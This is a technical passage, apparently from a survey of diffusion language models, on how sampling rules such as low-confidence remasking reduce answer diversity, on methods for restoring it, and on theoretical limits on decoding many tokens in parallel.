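| MATH-500 | 30.4 → 71.4 | 27.9 → 75.6 | 14.1 → 70.6 |
| MBPP | 40.7 → 67.1 | 34.9 → 78.7 | 15.0 → 71.8 |
| HumanEval | 40.5 → 67.1 | 34.5 → 83.0 | 12.4 → 64.9 |

Low-confidence remasking performs slightly better than left-to-right generation with a single attempt, but worse with 128. With 1,024 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, 21.3% of the problems (about 35) were solved only by left-to-right generation, and 0.6% (about 1) only by low-confidence remasking.

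Ni and colleagues attribute this to forking tokens, the points in a text where several continuations are still open. In mathematical reasoning, these are often connectives such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". A model that writes left to right must choose a connective when it reaches that position. A model that commits the surest tokens first skips the connective, writes some of what follows, and fills in the connective once the later text leaves little choice.

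Two observations support this account. On MATH-500, connectives were among the tokens that low-confidence remasking postponed most often. Their entropy when they were committed was also much lower than in left-to-right writing, although average entropy over all tokens was similar. The pattern held for a longer list of 26 connectives and related words.

Olausson and colleagues give the example of a model writing a function that could use either the numpy or the statistics library. The import line is the fork, where the model chooses a library, and they call the tokens in the function body that depend on this choice "anchors". If the model writes the anchors first, it has already decided which library to import. In their tests on LLaDA and Dream at temperature 0.8, low-confidence remasking also had a lower Pass@k than left-to-right generation on all four benchmarks.

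### Moved uncertainty and lost uncertainty

Low entropy at a postponed fork does not prove that the finished answers are less varied. By the chain rule,

$$H(\text{fork}) + H(\text{rest} \mid \text{fork}) = H(\text{rest}) + H(\text{fork} \mid \text{rest})$$

Suppose half of a model's programs use `numpy` and half use `statistics`. If the model generates the import line first, it picks the library there, and the body follows from that choice. If it generates the body first, it picks the library in the body, which determines the import line. The entropy at the import line then drops from 1 bit to 0, but half of the finished programs still use each library because the uncertainty has moved to a token in the body.

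Postponing a fork reduces variety only if something goes wrong with the tokens that the program commits first. Olausson and colleagues assume that the model's probabilities are overconfident about the anchors. A temperature below 1 can also make the order matter. Low-confidence remasking can remove the less likely option because draws compete to be kept.

To see how strong that last effect could be, suppose that 60% of the model's programs use numpy and 40% use statistics, and that the two versions differ at ten positions, including the import line. Any one of the ten tokens is enough to identify the library. At temperature 1, left-to-right writing and top-probability selection both produce the statistics version 40% of the time, even though top-probability selection can fill in the import line as late as low-confidence remasking does. Low-confidence remasking produces the statistics version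 only if all ten draws belong to it, which happens with probability $0.4^{10}$, or 0.01%.

### Testing the two explanations

Jeon and colleagues make this reply to the flexibility trap. They compared low-confidence remasking, top-probability selection and left-to-right generation on LLaDA and a later version, LLaDA-1.5, using the same four benchmarks. Like Ni and colleagues, they used a temperature of 0.6 and blocks of 32 tokens. They drew 64 answers per problem.

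Low-confidence remasking again had a substantially lower Pass@k. Top-probability selection came close to the Pass@k of left-to-right writing on both models, although it also starts with the surest positions. Jeon and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from rejecting less likely sampled tokens, not from leaving uncertain positions until later.

Top-probability selection does not fill positions strictly from left to right. On a scale where 0 means that two answers had the same filling order, pairs of answers under top-probability selection averaged 0.45 on GSM8K and 0.39 on HumanEval, while left-to-right writing would score 0. These scores don't rule out a looser left-to-right tendency, which could in principle make top-probability selection match left-to-right writing.

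However, Jeon and colleagues did not report how late top-probability selection commits the connectives, or how much entropy those tokens have by then. The rule can postpone forks, but the experiment does not show that it postpones them as much as low-confidence remasking does.

Results for other rules suggest that rejecting draws and favouring sure positions may both reduce diversity, with rejection having the larger effect. Instead of choosing the position with the highest top-token probability, a program can choose the one whose distribution has the lowest entropy, or the one with the largest margin between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens. Both rules still favour sure positions, but their scores depend on the distribution and not on the token drawn, so draws don't compete with each other.

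Fang and colleagues tested these rules on LLaDA at temperature 0.5, with one token per pass. The table shows the pass rate in percent for one attempt and for 16.

| Rule for choosing the position | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking | 34.9 → 46.5 | 41.0 → 57.3 | 48.4 → 64.5 |
| Lowest entropy | 29.4 → 60.6 | 38.7 → 67.0 | 44.4 → 75.1 |
| Largest margin | 28.6 → 59.4 | 35.0 → 61.0 | 45.1 → 71.6 |
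| Random | 25.1 → 63.0 | 19.6 → 54.9 | 27.9 → 68.5 |

The two rules that favour sure positions without comparing draws both beat low-confidence remasking after 16 attempts. The smallest gap, 3.7 points for the margin rule on HumanEval, could be chance, since the worst-case margin of error there is 5 points. The gaps on MATH-500 are about 13 and 14 points. These results are hard to explain if starting with sure positions is the main problem. They also count against the entropy ceiling's treatment of all three rules as equivalent forms of confidence gating.

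The gaps between low-confidence remasking and the entropy rule were smaller on WeDLM, a diffusion model with a built-in tendency to write left to right. After 32 attempts, the gaps were 2.4 points on MATH-500 and 4.5 points on HumanEval.

Ni and colleagues also tested the entropy and margin rules on HumanEval. Over many attempts, both did better than low-confidence remasking but worse than left-to-right generation. The remaining gap is the best evidence that postponement itself does some harm. It may also reflect how these rules score positions, because top-probability selection had almost no gap in the later study.

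Most of the other evidence for the flexibility trap fits either explanation:

- Pass@k on HumanEval fell steadily as Ni and colleagues increased the block size from 1. Larger blocks let the program postpone forks for longer, but they also put more draws in competition with each other.
- Low-confidence remasking did best at a higher temperature than left-to-right writing, and its best result was still worse. If forks have lost their entropy, more randomness might partly restore it. If the program rejects most unusual draws, it needs more of them for a few to survive.
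- Olausson and colleagues closed most of the gap by adding a position temperature, which makes the choice of position partly random. This lets the program reach a fork earlier, but because their code scores the drawn token, it also lets less likely draws survive.

Olausson and colleagues prove that, in their model, changing the ordinary temperature still leaves forks until after their anchors, so it can't restore the lost entropy. This argument for postponement is weaker than it looks because the proof assumes that each position is scored by its most likely token, as in top-probability selection. Under low-confidence remasking, the sampled tokens affect the order in which positions are committed, and the measurements on LLaDA show that this order varies more as the temperature rises.

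Random order is a poor test of either explanation. It neither compares draws nor favors positions where the model is confident, yet it solved fewer HumanEval problems than low-confidence remasking in both studies. It often makes the model choose a token before the necessary context is available, such as the 30th token when only the first is known. One answer that Ni and colleagues quote contains formulas with missing operands, and such broken answers lower Pass@k however varied they are.

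Three groups found that LLaDA solves fewer problems over many attempts with low-confidence remasking, so that result is solid. The evidence does not support the broader claim that flexible order itself causes the loss, because replacing the remasking rule in LLaDA at temperature 0.6, with blocks of 32, removes nearly all of the gap while leaving the order flexible.

Blocks of 32 tokens limit how long a program can postpone filling a position, so forks may matter more when the whole answer is one block. Repeating the block-size experiment with top-probability selection would separate the two explanations, because larger blocks would then allow more postponement without adding competition between draws. Another test would apply the second draw of Zhang and colleagues to LLaDA and measure Pass@k, changing only the token that the program commits and not the rule for choosing positions.

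## Sampling methods that restore diversity in diffusion models

The simplest way to recover the diversity that low-confidence remasking removes is to stop comparing sampled tokens, either by selecting positions by their top probability or by drawing a fresh token at the chosen position. Neither needs extra network evaluations. Several methods from 2026 try to do better without retraining the model, partly because reinforcement learning needs varied answers. They change the order in which the model fills positions, the tokens it writes, the prompt, or how one answer relates to the next.

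### A temperature for positions

Olausson and colleagues give the choice of position a temperature of its own. As in low-confidence remasking, the program draws a token $\tilde{x}_i$ at every masked position and looks up the model's probability for it. But it then picks the position at random, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i(\tilde{x}_i)^{1/T_{\text{pos}}}}{\sum_{j \in M} p_j(\tilde{x}_j)^{1/T_{\text{pos}}}}$$

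where $M$ is the set of masked positions and $T_{\text{pos}}$ is the position temperature. To commit several tokens in a pass, it picks several different positions in this way. As $T_{\text{pos}}$ approaches 0, the rule turns into low-confidence remasking. As it grows without limit, the order becomes random.

In the program that could import either `numpy` or `statistics`, assume that the token drawn at the import line has probability 0.4, that one drawn in the function body has probability 0.95, and that these figures hold until the sampler commits one of the two. Low-confidence remasking always commits the body token first. The import token goes first 0.02% of the time at a position temperature of 0.1, 15% at 0.5, 30% at 1, 39% at 2, and 50% in random order. This fits the HumanEval results, where a position temperature of 0.1 came close to low-confidence remasking, 2 came close to random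 order, and 0.5 and 1 worked best.

Jeon and colleagues point out that draws still compete under this rule, so it keeps some of the bias towards probable tokens. In the "the dog" example, "a" appears in 5.8% of texts at a position temperature of 1, compared with 1% under low-confidence remasking and 10% under top-probability selection.

The table shows LLaDA's pass rate, in percent, for one attempt and for 64, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8.

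| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence remasking | 78.8 → 98.0 | 34.1 → 73.4 | 41.8 → 70.7 | 39.1 → 67.4 |
| Position temperature 1 | 72.7 → 99.0 | 28.4 → 75.2 | 25.9 → 76.2 | 28.7 → 76.6 |
| Left to right | 75.9 → 99.0 | 29.6 → 77.0 | 26.8 → 76.8 | 30.3 → 76.8 |
| Random order | 55.5 → 99.3 | 20.4 → 74.6 | 11.5 → 61.6 | 14.9 → 67.2 |

Position temperature nearly matches left-to-right generation over many attempts, but it makes single answers worse. On HumanEval, low-confidence remasking outperforms position temperature up to 8 attempts and does worse at 16, so remasking is the better choice for a user who wants only a few programs.

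Unmasking tokens in random order can lower accuracy too much for the added diversity to compensate. On HumanEval, 11.5% of single answers pass, compared with 41.8% for low-confidence remasking, and random order still trails after 64 attempts. It catches up on mathematics with repeated attempts, perhaps because grading depends only on the final answer, whereas one misplaced token can break a program.

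The benefit also depends on the model. With Dream on HumanEval, position temperature cut the single-attempt pass rate from 57.0% to 32.8% and left the rate after 64 attempts unchanged at 87.2%. The method also fell further short of left-to-right generation on LLaDA-2-mini and SDAR, two models converted from autoregressive ones with relatively little diffusion training. Olausson and colleagues suspect such models perform poorly when generating tokens in random or near-random order.

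### Committing tokens by chance around a threshold

The other version of the method relaxes the rule that commits every draw whose probability exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Each draw now gets its own coin toss, and the program commits it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p_i(\tilde{x}_i) - \lambda)/T_{\text{pos}}}}$$

The experiments use $\lambda = 0.6$ and $T_{\text{pos}} = 0.1$. At these settings, a draw with probability 0.9 is accepted 95% of the time, one with probability 0.6 half the time, and one with probability 0.3 about 5% of the time. In every pass, an uncertain position therefore has a small chance of being filled early.

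Because many tokens can pass the threshold at once, LLaDA needed only 43 to 62 network evaluations per answer on the four benchmarks, compared with 139 to 243 for left-to-right writing. If anything, the comparison favors left-to-right writing, because its count stops at the end of the answer, while the threshold method's count continues until all 256 positions are full.

The threshold version does worse than left-to-right writing when both get the same number of attempts. After 32 attempts at each HumanEval problem, it had solved 62.7% of the problems, compared with 71.3% for left-to-right writing. The ranking reverses when Olausson and colleagues plot the pass rate against total network evaluations. Their figures give the following pass rates, in percent, for a budget of roughly 4,000 evaluations per problem. The number of answers each method can generate within that budget is in brackets.

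| Benchmark | Left to right | Fixed threshold | Threshold with position temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.8 (16) | 97.7 (96) | 98.3 (96) |
| MATH-500 | 64.0 (16) | 70.6 (64) | 73.5 (64) |
| HumanEval | 64.6 (16) | 64.2 (64) | 69.2 (64) |
| MBPP | 71.6 (32) | 66.8 (96) | 75.4 (96) |

On MATH-500, most of the gain comes from committing tokens in parallel. On the two programming benchmarks, a fixed threshold is no better than left-to-right generation, and the gain comes from the added randomness. The HumanEval gap is less certain than the others because each pass rate has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points. With Dream on MATH-500, the two threshold rules scored almost the same after 96 answers, at 82.2% and 82.6%.

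Extra variety is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. When Olausson and colleagues took LLaDA's most common answer to each mathematics problem, the new rule did better than left-to-right generation on small budgets but worse on large ones, because its wrong answers were more varied, which spread out the votes. When a separate model scored the answers and chose the best, the new rule again did better.

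### Looking ahead before committing a token

The rules above judge a token by its own probability. Fang and colleagues also consider the text that could follow it. Their target is the whole-answer power distribution with exponent $\alpha$. If $s$ is the text filled in so far, the exact weight of token $v$ at position $i$ is

$$p_i(v \mid s)^{\alpha} \times \sum_y q(y \mid s, v)^{\alpha}$$

where $y$ runs over all the ways to fill the remaining positions and $q$ is the model's probability for each of them. The first factor is ordinary sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$. The second has far too many terms to compute. With ten masks left and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ completions.

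Fang and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, which treats the remaining positions as independent of each other once $v$ is in place. The sum over completions then becomes a product with one factor per position:

$$W(v) = \prod_j \sum_u p_j(u \mid s, v)^{\alpha}$$

A single network evaluation, with $v$ filled in, supplies every probability in this product. That is still too expensive to repeat for 50,000 candidate tokens, so the program uses a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, a standard way to sample from a distribution by comparing a few candidates at a time:

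1. Choose a masked position and draw a token $x$ there at temperature $1/\alpha$.
2. Draw more candidates from the same distribution, four for LLaDA or eight for WeDLM.
3. Put each candidate in place, run the network on all the resulting texts in one batch, and compute $W$ for each.
4. Go through the candidates in turn, replacing $x$ with candidate $y$ with probability $\min(1, W(y)/W(x))$.
5. Commit the token that is left.

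In the earlier example, token A has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely endings, and token B has probability 0.4 and one ending. If each ending is a single token and $\alpha = 2$, $W$ is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$ for A and 1 for B. The first draw gives A 69% of the time. After that, a candidate B always replaces A, while a candidate A replaces B only one time in ten. After four more candidates, the program holds A 26% of the time, not far from the target of 18%.

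The example shows that this lookahead favours tokens that make the rest of the text more certain over tokens that leave more options open. Each factor in $W$ is at most 1 and reaches 1 only when a single token is possible at that position. Fang and colleagues argue that the correction stops the model from settling on one line of reasoning too early. The improvement over many attempts more probably comes from better individual answers and from draws at different positions not competing with each other.

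With LLaDA, the sampler solved 36.0% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt and 70.0% in 16, compared with 29.4% and 60.6% for choosing the position with the lowest entropy. With 16 attempts at each coding problem, it solved 2.5 percentage points more of HumanEval, a difference that could be due to chance, and 2.7 points more of MBPP. With WeDLM, both methods solved 87.5% of MATH-500 problems in 32 attempts. The sampler did better on two sets of harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, but each set has only 30 problems and a margin of error of up to 8 points.

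These gains require much more computation. The program scores up to five candidate texts for every token on LLaDA and nine on WeDLM, so a 256-token answer from LLaDA can take 1,280 network evaluations instead of 256. Scoring the candidates in one batch avoids extra waiting between steps but doesn't reduce the computation. The comparison holds the number of answers fixed, not the number of evaluations, so it is unclear whether five times as many ordinary answers would do just as well. Some of the computation may be unnecessary. On one AIME set, WeDLM accepted 97% to 99% of candidates, probably because most of them repeated the token already in place.

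Pass@k can count an answer as a solution even when its reasoning is wrong. In one of the problems that only this sampler solved, the answer gave the correct final number, 104, but reached it from coordinates that contradict the question and a false volume. Fang and colleagues think the model had memorised the answer and generated steps to fit it.

### One uncertain token at the start

Jeon and colleagues' entropy-guided initialisation changes only the first step of top-probability position selection. While the whole answer is still masked, the program finds the position with the highest entropy and samples a token there at temperature 0.9. It then uses top-probability selection as usual, at temperature 0.6. The method needs no extra network evaluations because the first pass already gives the entropy at every position.

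Everything the model writes afterwards has to fit that first token, so different first tokens lead to different texts. The order in which the model fills in tokens also changes, and the average difference in order between two HumanEval answers rose from 0.39 to 0.52.

To measure how well repeated attempts rescue problems that one attempt fails, the researchers use Potential@k:

$$\text{Potential@}k = \frac{\sum_i \text{Pass@}k(i)\,\big(1 - \text{Pass@}1(i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(1 - \text{Pass@}1(i)\big)}$$

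Here $i$ indexes the problems. Jeon and colleagues compute Pass@1 from one greedy answer per problem, so it is 0 or 1 for each. Potential@k is therefore the average Pass@k over the problems that greedy decoding gets wrong.

| Benchmark and sampler | Potential@8 | Potential@16 | Potential@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, left to right | 34.5 | 41.8 | 54.5 |
| HumanEval, entropy-guided | 38.5 | 49.1 | 69.7 |
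| GSM8K, left to right | 74.8 | 83.0 | 93.0 |
| GSM8K, entropy-guided | 80.4 | 86.8 | 94.0 |

The rise from 54.5 to 69.7 in the last HumanEval column probably represents about 15 more problems solved, since the scores would fit 54 and 69 solved out of 99 failed problems. The wording of the programs hardly became more varied, with diversity (100 minus Self-BLEU) at 57.2 for left-to-right writing and 58.8 for the new method.

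The change includes a higher temperature for one token, so Jeon and colleagues also raised the temperature of the first token in left-to-right writing to 0.9. This had little effect, but the opening word of an answer may be nearly certain, in which case a higher temperature would rarely change it. A stronger control would keep top-probability selection and draw the first token at a random position. Without it, the experiment cannot show whether high entropy matters or whether any early token in an unusual place would have the same effect. The most uncertain position in an empty answer need not be a point where the reasoning could branch, since the model may have no information yet about what belongs there.

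### Answers that avoid each other

When a program samples every answer independently, nothing stops the tenth from repeating the first. Lamont, Walder and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch for Pass@k?*, generate a batch of answers together and push each one away from those before it. Every pass includes these steps:

1. The network outputs its scores for every answer in the batch, as usual.
2. For each answer $i$, the program builds a vector $v_i$ with one entry per token in the vocabulary. The entry is the highest probability that the token has at any position, or 1 if the answer already contains it.
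3. The program finds $\text{proj}(v_i)$, the part of $v_i$ that some combination of the earlier answers' vectors can reproduce.
4. It nudges the scores to make the remainder, $\lVert v_i - \text{proj}(v_i) \rVert$, longer. A confidence score scales the nudge, which is stronger in early passes.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "return" and "for". The first answer has the vector (1, 0), and the second currently has (0.9, 0.2). Subtracting the part of the second vector that overlaps with the first leaves (0, 0.2), so the method raises the score of "for" in the second answer. The vectors ignore word order, so two programs with the same words in a different order have identical vectors, but renaming a variable counts as a real difference.

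Lamont and colleagues tested LLaDA on HumanEval and on 200 GSM8K problems, generating answers in batches of 16. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in the batch, at a medium push strength of 16.

| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, independent | 19.5 | 33.5 | 42.7 | 41.8 | 7.7 |
| HumanEval, pushed apart | 41.5 | 48.8 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 33.7 |
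| GSM8K, independent | 61.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K, pushed apart | 74.6 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 83.1 |

At temperature 0, independent sampling produces the same answer 16 times, and pushing the answers apart more than doubles the HumanEval score by itself. At temperatures of 1.5 and above, the method tended to make answers more alike, so its gains there come from more coherent text, not diversity. Pushing all the answers in a batch apart at once worked less well, with a best HumanEval score of 46.6%.

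The method needs no extra network evaluations and added 4% to 6% to the running time. On HumanEval, a push of up to 16 did not lower the accuracy of single answers, although stronger pushes reduced the batch score. On GSM8K, stronger pushes lowered the accuracy of single answers but kept raising the batch score, to a maximum of 88.6%.

Pooling 640 answers per problem from all the runs and temperatures indicates which problems each method can solve at all. On HumanEval, the number solved at least once rose from 110 to 129 out of 164. On GSM8K, it fell from 198 to 195 out of 200, so there the method found correct answers sooner but did not solve new problems.

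### Noise in the prompt

*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) describes a method that adds random noise to the vectors representing the prompt tokens during the earlier passes, so each answer starts from a slightly different version of the prompt. The noise falls to zero before the final passes, which use the original prompt.

Plain noise can push the vectors outside the range the network has learned to handle. The program therefore restores their overall mean and spread, mixes in some of the original vectors, and resets each vector to its original length. Without these corrections, a quality score for the outputs fell from 7.30 to 6.73.

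The schedule is based on an experiment that added noise during only a short stretch of passes. Early noise changed the meaning of the text much more than late noise, which mostly changed the wording. A comparison of full schedules with the same total noise gives weaker support. Semantic diversity here is measured among outputs for the same prompt and multiplied by 100.

| Noise schedule | Semantic diversity | Quality |
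|---|---|---|
| Early and fading | 36.8 | 6.44 |
| Early only | 37.6 | 6.20 |
| Late only | 36.3 | 6.24 |
| Throughout | 34.9 | 6.24 |

Late noise produced almost as much diversity as the fading schedule. The timing may matter more for quality than for diversity, though the differences are small and have no margins of error.

This is the only one of these methods with substantial tests on open-ended writing. The researchers used story prompts, creative-writing requests from real users, and NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many acceptable answers. They tested two diffusion models, LLaDA and TraDo, the second of which writes in blocks of four tokens. The table shows semantic diversity at temperature 1.

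| Task | LLaDA | LLaDA with noise | TraDo | TraDo with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 25.8 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 29.8 |
| Story prompts | 34.8 | 41.0 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Creative-writing requests | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.6 | 35.7 |

LLaDA gained more than TraDo on every task, perhaps because TraDo's blocks of four tokens leave little room to develop an idea before fixing the words. GPT-4o's ratings of LLaDA's stories fell by 0.1 or less for creativity, coherence and writing quality, and rose by 0.24 for relevance.

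Diversity scores need to be read alongside quality scores, because nonsense can also score as diverse. In one experiment, replacing the usual noise with noise that produces more extreme values raised semantic diversity slightly, from 40.1 to 42.1, but the output was mostly nonsense and its quality score fell from 6.45 to 1.43.

The study also compared correct answers with each other, which Pass@k does not measure. On programming problems that LLaDA solved at least three times in five under every sampler, repetition of program structures among correct answers fell from 58% to 46%. Single-answer accuracy did not fall. The method needs no extra network evaluations and added 0.2% to the running time.

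### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it changes | Do answers depend on each other? | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position temperature, fixed number per pass | Order | No | No extra |
| Position temperature, threshold | Order and number of tokens per pass | No | About a fifth to a third of left-to-right writing |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampler | Tokens | No | Up to 5 per token on LLaDA, 9 on WeDLM |
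| Entropy-guided initialisation | First position and its temperature | No | No extra |
| Pushing answers apart | Token probabilities | Yes | No extra |
| Noise in the prompt | Token probabilities, through the prompt | No | No extra |

The published scores can't be used to rank these methods because the test conditions differ too much. With ordinary sampling, LLaDA solved 62.4% of HumanEval problems within 16 attempts in tests by Olausson and colleagues, 57.3% in tests by Fang and colleagues, and at best 42.7% in tests by Lamont and colleagues. Lamont and colleagues used a compressed version of the model, limited answers to 64 tokens and committed two tokens per pass. Their best result when pushing answers apart from one another was 51.6%, which is still below the other two groups' results with ordinary sampling. The method might help less in a stronger set-up.

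The size of each gain also depends on the baseline. Entropy-guided initialisation improved on top-probability selection, the method it builds on. Position temperature and prompt noise were compared mainly with low-confidence remasking, which discards so much variety that almost any added randomness could help. Top-probability selection with an entropy-guided first token is therefore a sensible default for someone who wants many attempts at a problem whose answers can be checked. The threshold rule is attractive when the number of network evaluations is the main limit.

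There is much less evidence for stories and ideas. The prompt-noise study ran LLaDA with low-confidence remasking in blocks of 128 tokens, where many sampled tokens are candidates to be kept at each step. It compared its method mostly with top-k, top-p and min-p, which restrict variety by design. Running the same writing prompts with top-probability selection would show how much of the diversity gain depends on noise.

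## Why predicting many words at once breaks format, and how valid output is enforced

Diffusion models can save time by committing several tokens in each pass, but they draw those tokens independently, so the tokens may not fit together. A little of this factorisation error can be harmless in a story but often makes a JSON record invalid.

Suppose an answer needs a pair of brackets, and "[ ]" and "{ }" are equally likely. The network correctly gives "[" and "{" a probability of 50% each at the first position, and "]" and "}" 50% each at the second. If the program draws both brackets in one pass, it gets "[ }" or "{ ]" half the time. With five such pairs, all five match in only $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of outputs.

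If the program commits the opening bracket first, the network takes it as input in the next pass and gives the matching closing bracket a probability of 100%. The table shows how often all five pairs match when the network's probabilities are exact.

| How the program draws the ten brackets | Passes | All pairs match |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 3% |
| Five at random positions, then the other five | 2 | 30% |
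| Two at random positions each time | 5 | 76% |
| One at a time | 10 | 100% |
| The five opening brackets, then the five closing ones | 2 | 100% |

Drawing one token per pass always removes the error, so drawing more trades validity for speed. The last row shows that two passes can be enough if tokens that depend on each other are drawn in different passes, but these dependencies are usually unknown to the program.

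Committing only high-probability tokens reduces the error but does not remove it. If each pair is "[ ]" with probability 95%, drawing both brackets at once gives a mismatch 9.5% of the time, and all five pairs match in 61% of outputs. *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering* (2026) proves that low entropy at each position does not guarantee a small error. Its counterexample is a text containing pairs of identical tokens. Both tokens in a pair have the same entropy, so a rule that takes positions in order of entropy draws them together. At temperature 0, both ends of the 95% pair would take the more likely bracket and always match, but every output would be the same.

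### How many passes are enough?

The usual measure of the error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution of texts $P$ and the distribution $Q$ that the sampler produces:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the program draws every token in one pass from exact probabilities, this error equals the total correlation, which is the sum of the entropies of the individual tokens minus the entropy of the whole text. The ten brackets have 1 bit of entropy each, but the whole answer has only 5 bits, so the error is 5 bits. *ParallelBench* (2025) proves that even an ideal model cannot avoid this error in a single pass, and that the lowest achievable error falls as the number of passes rises, reaching zero at one token per pass.

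The KL divergence also limits how much invalid output there can be. If every text under $P$ is valid and the divergence is in bits, then

$$\text{Val}(Q) \ge 2^{-\text{KL}(P \| Q)}$$

If the divergence over the whole text is 5 bits, at least 1 output in 32 is valid, which matches the 3% in the table. Keeping the divergence below 0.014 bits is enough to make at least 99% of outputs valid.

Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, show that the number of passes needed depends on whether one counts errors per token or per text. Their token error rate is perplexity, and their sequence error rate is the probability of an output that the target language does not allow, or one minus validity. They prove two results for models that have learned the probabilities almost exactly:

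- In an n-gram language, each token depends only on the $n-1$ tokens before it. For long enough texts, about $(n-1)/\epsilon^n$ passes bring the log-perplexity within a margin proportional to $\epsilon$ of the best possible value, regardless of the text's length.
- There is a language with 16 different tokens and a hidden internal state for which more than half of the outputs are invalid unless the number of passes grows at least in proportion to the text's length.

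In experiments on artificial languages, small diffusion models came close to autoregressive perplexity with about 64 passes for texts of up to 512 tokens. The autoregressive models produced no invalid texts, while the diffusion models still produced some with 2,048 passes. Imperfect learning may explain part of that gap. Factorisation error may also contribute, because the sampler unmasks each token at a random time and, even with 2,048 passes, about 64 pairs of tokens in a 512-token text would share a pass by chance.

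The results on ordinary language follow the same pattern. A diffusion model that generated 1,024 tokens in 32 passes matched the perplexity of GPT-2 Medium's output, as scored by a larger GPT-2. Another diffusion model's accuracy on school mathematics fell sharply when it used fewer passes than there were tokens in the answer.

Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, prove a more favourable bound that holds for any distribution of texts, provided the program fills positions in random order. If no pass draws more than $s$ tokens, the average error satisfies

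$$\text{KL} \le \frac{2^{\lceil \log_2 s \rceil} - 1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} I(X^i; X^{-i}) + \varepsilon_{\text{train}}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text, and $I(X^i; X^{-i})$ is the mutual information between token $i$ and all the others, which measures how much knowing the others reduces uncertainty about it. The last term is the error from imperfect training, which extra passes do not reduce.

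The proof compares drawing $s$ tokens together with drawing them in two halves. Drawing them together loses the information that the first half gives about the second, which on average is at most $s/2L$ times the sum. Repeating the halving until each pass draws one token, where the error is zero, gives the bound. For the ten brackets drawn two at a time, the bound is 1 bit and the true average error is 0.56 bits.

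When all passes are the same size, the error is inversely proportional to the number of passes, so halving it takes about twice as many. Under the n-gram result of Feng and colleagues, halving it takes $2^n$ times as many. Li and Cai also show that their rate is the best possible for some schedules, up to a constant factor.

Li and Cai's bound is consistent with the pessimistic result, although they do not study the sequence error rate. If a text doubles in length and each token shares as much information with the rest as before, the same number of passes gives the same error per token and the same effect on perplexity. But the error of the whole text doubles, so guaranteeing the same validity takes twice as many passes.

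*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2025) shows that a diffusion model can do much better when it has scratch space for intermediate steps. The paper measures a task by the depth of a circuit that performs it, which is the number of rounds needed when independent operations run at the same time. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs, for example, takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds. With scratch space, a diffusion model needs only $d$ passes to generate anything a circuit of depth $d$ can generate, while an autoregressive model that simulates the circuit needs a number of steps proportional to the total number of operations. In the bracket example, the diffusion model could write five random choices in the scratch space and then all ten brackets in the next pass.

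| | Feng and colleagues | Li and Cai | Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | n-gram languages; one hard language | Any | Any that a circuit can generate |
| Positions filled in each pass | Random | Random | Chosen to suit the task |
| Scratch space | No | No | Yes |
| Network | Has learned the text's probabilities almost exactly | Has a given training error | Built for the task |
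| Passes needed | Independent of length for perplexity; proportional to length for validity | Inversely proportional to the allowed error | Depth of the circuit |

The circuit theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training on ordinary text would produce one. The results for random positions are therefore a better guide to current models, although better schedules can improve on them. *Optimal Inference Schedules for Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the number of passes can scale, up to logarithmic factors, with the smaller of two measures of dependence, the total correlation and the dual total correlation. The dual total correlation is the entropy of the whole text minus the sum of each token's entropy given all the others. For 100 brackets that are all of the same kind, the total correlation is 99 bits but the dual total correlation is only 1 bit, and predicting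 one bracket in the first pass determines the other 99.

That example suggests starting with small passes. *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (2026) supports this in an exactly solvable model where nearby tokens are correlated. The best schedule draws few tokens at first and many later, because early tokens share the most information with those still masked. This schedule reduces the computation needed to generate very predictable text in parallel. Confidence thresholds have a different drawback. *From Bits to Rounds* (2025) proves that they make the number of passes grow with the amount of information in the text, even if many tokens are independent and could safely share a pass.

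### Tokens that cannot change and lengths fixed in advance

In the standard sampling loop, a token never changes once committed, so a mismatched bracket stays in the text even if later passes make the mistake obvious. To correct such errors, some methods turn doubtful tokens back into masks (remasking), and others replace them directly (revision).

Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen prove that either ability adds real power. Their test is to generate strings of 0s and 1s at random with an even number of 1s, without scratch space. A model of limited depth that cannot change its tokens can't do this in a fixed number of passes, because the last tokens depend on all the others. With revision, it takes two passes:

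1. Draw every digit at random except the last, which is 0. For four digits, this might give 1100.
2. Keep the first digit, and replace each of the others with 1 if it differed from its left neighbour and 0 if it did not. This gives 1010.

The result always has an even number of 1s, and every such string is equally likely. Revision also saves space, because the model can overwrite intermediate results it no longer needs.

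Existing models have to learn which tokens to change. PURL, the method in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026), trains a model to do this during generation. In each evaluation, the network produces new tokens for the masks, replacements for committed tokens, and scores that determine which positions to update.

Revising several tokens at once can repeat the original mistake. Given "[ }", a network that revises each bracket separately would change "[" to "{" to match the closing bracket and "}" to "]" to match the opening one, producing "{ ]". To fix the mismatch, one bracket has to stay the same while the other changes. Remasking can also reduce variety, as Frković and colleagues found with WINO.

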